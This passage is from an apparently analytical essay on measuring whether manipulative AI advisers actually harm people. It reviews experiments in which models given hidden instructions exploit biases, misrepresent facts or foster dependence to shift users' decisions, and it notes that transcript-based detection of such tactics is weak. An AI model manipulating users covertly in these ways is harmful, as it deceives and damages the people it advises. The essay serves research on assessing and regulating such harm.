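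The effects were largest in finance, where participants divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. Among those who were given arguments against the fund they initially preferred, 65 percent switched after talking to the manipulative version, 62 percent after talking to the other version and 35 percent after reading the cards. Participants could then stake a small bonus on their chosen split. About 62 percent of those who talked to the manipulative version did so, compared with 60 percent of those who talked to the other version and 52 percent of the card readers.

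Akbulut and colleagues treat these changes as a proxy for harmful outcomes, but the rules they gave participants suggest that some of the changes were harmless. American and British participants could stake $1 or £1. The stake would double if their split returned more than 5 percent, halve if it lost more than 5 percent, and otherwise come back unchanged. The study described the risky fund as gaining 25 percent or more in a good year and losing 25 percent or more in a bad one. For someone who put everything in that fund, and who gave a good year a probability of q, staking the bonus was therefore worth

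q − (1 − q)/2

This is the same formula as for the minister's report with x at 1/2. At a belief of 0.4 the participant gains 10 cents on average, and at 0.1 the participant loses 35. (The calculation assumes that the payout depended on a single good or bad year.)

The stable fund was supposed to gain about 8 percent in a good year and lose about 2 percent in a bad one, so a stake placed entirely on it would either double or come back unchanged. If the model persuaded someone to make that bet, they were at least as well off in both cases, so the advice passes even the strictest belief-neutral test. Some changes of mind had no effect on the bonus. One of the study's examples is a person who cuts their share in the risky fund from 70 to 40 percent. With either share, the stake doubles if the risky fund has a typical good year and halves if it has a typical bad one, whatever happens to the stable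 fund.

The data can't show how many participants gained or lost, because the funds were fictitious and nobody ran the market simulation that was supposed to decide the payouts. Participants also didn't say how likely they thought a good year was. Their initial split between the funds is a poor substitute for that estimate, because someone who cared only about expected profit would put everything in one fund. A 60 to 40 split reflects a dislike of risk or a wish to hedge, as well as a belief about how likely a good year was.

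The choice of control group also affects the results. In health, the AI version told not to deceive strengthened existing preferences in 50 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the cards shown to the control group. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. The finance cards strengthened preferences in only 17 percent of cases. A comparison with slanted cards is useful if people would otherwise have read a slanted leaflet, but it doesn't show what would have happened without any advice.

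In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, then let them give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. Whether giving more left them worse off depends on how much they valued the donation. Suppose a participant thinks a donated pound is worth £1.50 if the charity uses it well and nothing if it doesn't. Giving an extra 21.3 pence is then worth about +4 pence to her if she puts the chance of good use at 0.8, and about −5 pence if she puts it at 0.5. The researchers recorded how much participants supported the charity beforehand, but that doesn't tell us how likely they thought good use was or how much money they thought it was worth.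 An assessor could settle part of the question by checking what the AI system told donors about the charity's results.

Larger sums may leave people harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a control group received no advice. People preferred the AI system's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to donate. This is some evidence against both harm and benefit, at least from this kind of advice. However, only the groups that received advice stated a provisional choice before their final one. People may stick to a choice they have already stated, so asking for one could have hidden part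 of the advice's effect.

### Professionals and questions with known answers

A doctor who follows bad advice can harm a patient who never saw it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatment plans for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one part of the study, an AI system advised them which plan to avoid, and its advice was good in three cases and poor in the other three. When it wrongly warned against a high-quality plan, clinicians chose that plan 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for clinicians without AI advice. When the warning was justified, it made almost no difference (5.0 percent compared with 5.2), because few clinicians chose the plan even without the warning.

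This comes closer to showing harm than a shift in a rating, because the researchers had a standard for judging the plans and compared advice with no advice. But a clinician who abandons one good plan may choose another. When the warning was wrong, the plans closest to the rejected one were more likely to be the best available than the remaining plans (odds ratio 2.9). The fall of 11 percentage points therefore doesn't show how many patients would have received worse treatment. For that, an assessor would compare the average quality of all the plans chosen with and without the advice. That comparison doesn't depend on anyone's prior, as long as the quality ratings are sound.

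Harm is easier to score when the questions have known answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were much less likely to withhold judgement when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Suppose, as with the minister's payoffs, that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns nothing. Advice that turns an "I don't know" into a wrong answer then leaves the person worse off by 1, and we can calculate this without measuring how far the advice moved their beliefs.

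In the same experiments, participants asked for the AI system's advice much less often when they could earn money. The chance to earn money also made them more accurate when they had AI advice, but not without it. Experiments without stakes may therefore exaggerate how much the same advice would harm people with something to lose.

| Study | What participants stated beforehand | What was at stake for them | What the researchers compared the advice with | What the data can support |
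|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Agreement with a proposal | Nothing measured | Unrelated chat | Size and duration of the change in attitude |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Support for the charity, willingness to give | Up to £1 | Unrelated chat | Money given, but not its value to the giver |
| Shen and colleagues | Agreement and confidence | Nothing | Ordinary assistant | Effect of hidden aims on beliefs |
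| Smith and colleagues | Agreement and confidence | Nothing | Same assistant without labels | Effect of the labels |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Split between two funds | A small bonus on invented funds | Slanted cards | Gain at any belief an assessor supplies |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Provisional split, in the advice groups | Share of a £97 prize | No advice | Effect on giving |
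| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | Not needed for this comparison | Quality of the patient's treatment | Unaided clinicians | An outcome test, if the ratings are sound |

None of these studies recorded both a probability for a checkable fact and payoffs that depend on that fact, so they can't show whether participants gained or lost, judged by their own priors. The no-betting and good-faith tests also need payoffs that most of these studies didn't measure.

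### When the process and the result point different ways

Many definitions of manipulation cover how an adviser influences someone, but not whether the outcome is bad for that person. Akbulut and colleagues call influence manipulative if it deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They argue that this always does "process harm" because it disrespects the person's right to deliberate. It does "outcome harm" only if the attempt also succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests. Their experiment measures whether the attempt succeeds, but not whether the result is against the person's interests.

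Shen and colleagues also separate the two questions. To identify manipulation, they look at whether the adviser hides its aim, exploits a weakness and tailors its approach to the individual, though it need not do all three. They then ask whether the influence was good or bad. In one of their examples, a user feels lonely. An assistant with a harmful aim encourages the user to depend on it, while one with a benevolent aim offers support that leaves the user independent. If neither reveals its aim, both have influenced the user covertly, but only the first has acted against the user's interests.

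Judgments of the process and the result can differ in either direction. If a model frightens someone into staking a dollar on the stable fund, the process is bad, but by the study's figures the result can't be worse than keeping the dollar. If a model calmly and truthfully argues for the risky fund, and the fund's chance of a good year is really 0.1, the process may be acceptable, but the person still loses 35 cents on average. The adviser in the running case is closer to the second example, because the minister knows how the report works but still loses 0.35 when the result is calculated from the adviser's prior.

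Counting manipulative tactics is an unreliable way to estimate harm. In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of responses from the version told to use them and 8.8 percent of responses from the other version, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed and resented them. Shen and colleagues applied nine existing measures of manipulation or persuasiveness to their conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14.

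Even the process can be hard to judge from a transcript. When two researchers working with Smith and colleagues labelled the tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more often than chance. The interface worked because its labels came from the assistant's own choice of tactic, which it had to make before writing each reply. An assessor investigating a real adviser should ask for its instructions and any record of its planning, which are better evidence of a hidden aim than the wording of its replies.

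As Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to, so a bad process alone is not a violation. If the harm has already happened, an assessor can look for an actual loss. If it hasn't, the assessor has to estimate its probability, which may depend on whose prior is used. With x at 2/3, the chance that the report leads the minister to approve a bad project is 0.40 by her prior and 0.60 by the adviser's. If a court took "likely" to mean more probable than not, the harm would be likely only by the adviser's prior. The court would also have to decide whether the loss was significant. An honest report that both parties understand would probably fall outside the ban anyway, because it isn't subliminal and doesn't obviously exploit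 a vulnerability.

Experiments can't easily show that a system meets this condition, because researchers aren't allowed to inflict significant harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes for this reason, and they suggest that minor harm to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. Their results are better evidence that a model can change people's decisions than that it causes harm significant enough to meet the legal condition.

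### Whether an AI adviser has a prior

Several of the tests use the adviser's prior, but an AI system's arguments don't reveal one. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the same model to promote the risky fund to some participants and the stable fund to others. Researchers would have to ask the model separately, without those instructions, what probability it gives to a good year.

The answer counts as a prior only if it is reasonably stable. An assessor could give the system the minister's file in many fresh conversations, asking in some for the chance that the project succeeds and in others for the chance that it fails. If it gives 0.4 for success and 0.75 for failure, no single prior fits both answers, because they add up to more than 1. Suppose its implied probability of success ranges from 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the wording. With x at 1/2, the minister's gain then ranges from −0.125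 to +0.175, so the assessor can't tell whether she gains or loses by the system's estimate. If every answer implies a probability of success between 0.05 and 0.15, she loses whatever the wording.

A good-faith test may have to consider the beliefs of someone other than the AI adviser. In these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden aims. In ordinary use, a company may write the instructions that make an assistant recommend its products. If the company's analysts think most customers will lose by following the advice, the company can't defend itself by citing a hopeful forecast from the assistant. If the assistant favours a product because of its training and nobody instructed it to, it may be that nobody expected the customer to lose. The complaint about bad faith is then weaker, even though the customer's loss is the same.

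The test also depends on whether the adviser expected the receiver to follow the advice, and AI systems can misjudge this. Shen and colleagues asked four models to read a conversation and predict the participant's final rating. The models were better than chance at predicting whose rating would change and in which direction, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their average errors ranged from 14.3 to 16.6 points. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, smaller than that of two of the four models. GPT-4o had the smallest error, but it slightly underestimated how much ratings would change. Newer models might do better, but an AI adviser's prediction that a client will ignore its recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation was harmless.

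The weight an AI system's probability deserves depends on the system's record with similar questions. If a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. An AI system is easier to check than a human adviser because it can forecast hundreds of old projects in a day, as long as their results weren't in its training data. Suppose it gives 200 such projects a probability of 0.1 and 40 of them succeed. The true rate is then probably between 15 and 26 percent, so the system is too pessimistic about such projects. An assessor could read its 0.1 as roughly 0.2. At that probability, the minister loses 0.20 where she would have lost 0.35. This correction wouldn't show that the system had acted in bad faith, since 0.1 could have been its honest answer.

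### A study that could establish harm

To establish harm, researchers would need decisions with known results, payoffs fixed in advance, and a record of what people believed before the advice. They could use real projects that have already succeeded or failed, with the names removed so that participants can't look them up. Each participant would start with £2 and approve or reject one project. Approving a project that succeeded would add £1, approving one that failed would take £1 away, and rejecting a project would leave the money unchanged.

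Before receiving any advice, participants in the new study say how likely they think the project is to succeed, how sure they are and what they would decide. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants similarly give an initial judgement and their confidence in it before they see the AI system's message. When they receive advice, they also rate their confidence in the recommendation. Participants in the new study could instead estimate how often the adviser recommends a bad project, and researchers could compare their estimates with the true rate. Some participants in every group should skip the initial questions, to show whether answering them changes the final decision.

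Researchers would then assign participants at random to one of four groups:

1. No advice.
2. A neutral summary of the evidence that the AI adviser has.
3. An AI adviser with instructions to help the participant decide well.
4. The same AI adviser with a hidden instruction to win approval.

Comparing the fourth group with the first shows whether the advice was worse than no advice. Comparing it with the second shows whether the persuasion left people better or worse off than the facts alone, and comparing it with the third isolates the effect of the hidden instruction. A fifth group could have the same adviser as the fourth, plus the labels that Smith and colleagues tested, to test whether the labels save people money as well as keeping their beliefs steady.

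The main measurement is how much the advice raises the approval rate, separately for good projects (a) and bad ones (b). Per decision, the gain in pounds is

G(q) = qa − (1 − q)b

In the running case, a is 1 and b is x, but real participants will respond less consistently. Suppose 500 people judge good projects without advice and 500 with it, and the same numbers judge bad projects. Advice raises approval from 20 to 80 percent for good projects and from 20 to 50 percent for bad ones, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. At a belief of 0.4, each participant gains 6 pence on average, with a margin of error of about 4 pence. At a belief of 0.1, each loses 21 pence on average, with a margin of error of about 5 pence. The break-even belief is again 1/3. Assessors who disagree about q could use the same results.

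To judge participants by their own priors, researchers would have to estimate a and b separately for groups of people who started with similar beliefs, since someone with a prior of 0.1 won't respond to advice in the same way as someone with a prior of 0.4. This requires a larger sample. If a group loses money when judged by its own prior, the researchers should check whether its members overestimated the adviser's reliability.

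The study should also let participants buy extra facts for a few pence each, and record which ones they check. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends that audits of AI systems record verification and further searches as well as final decisions, because advice can discourage people from finding things out for themselves. The money participants save by buying fewer facts counts towards their gain, but if they stop checking because the adviser falsely claimed to have checked everything, they may lose much more than they save.

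Researchers should vary the stakes in the study, since people ask for less AI advice when money depends on the answer. They should also repeat it with officials who approve projects for a living, using files from their own field. Officials might be better than online volunteers at spotting a weak case, or quicker to trust a familiar kind of report, and testing only volunteers can't show which.
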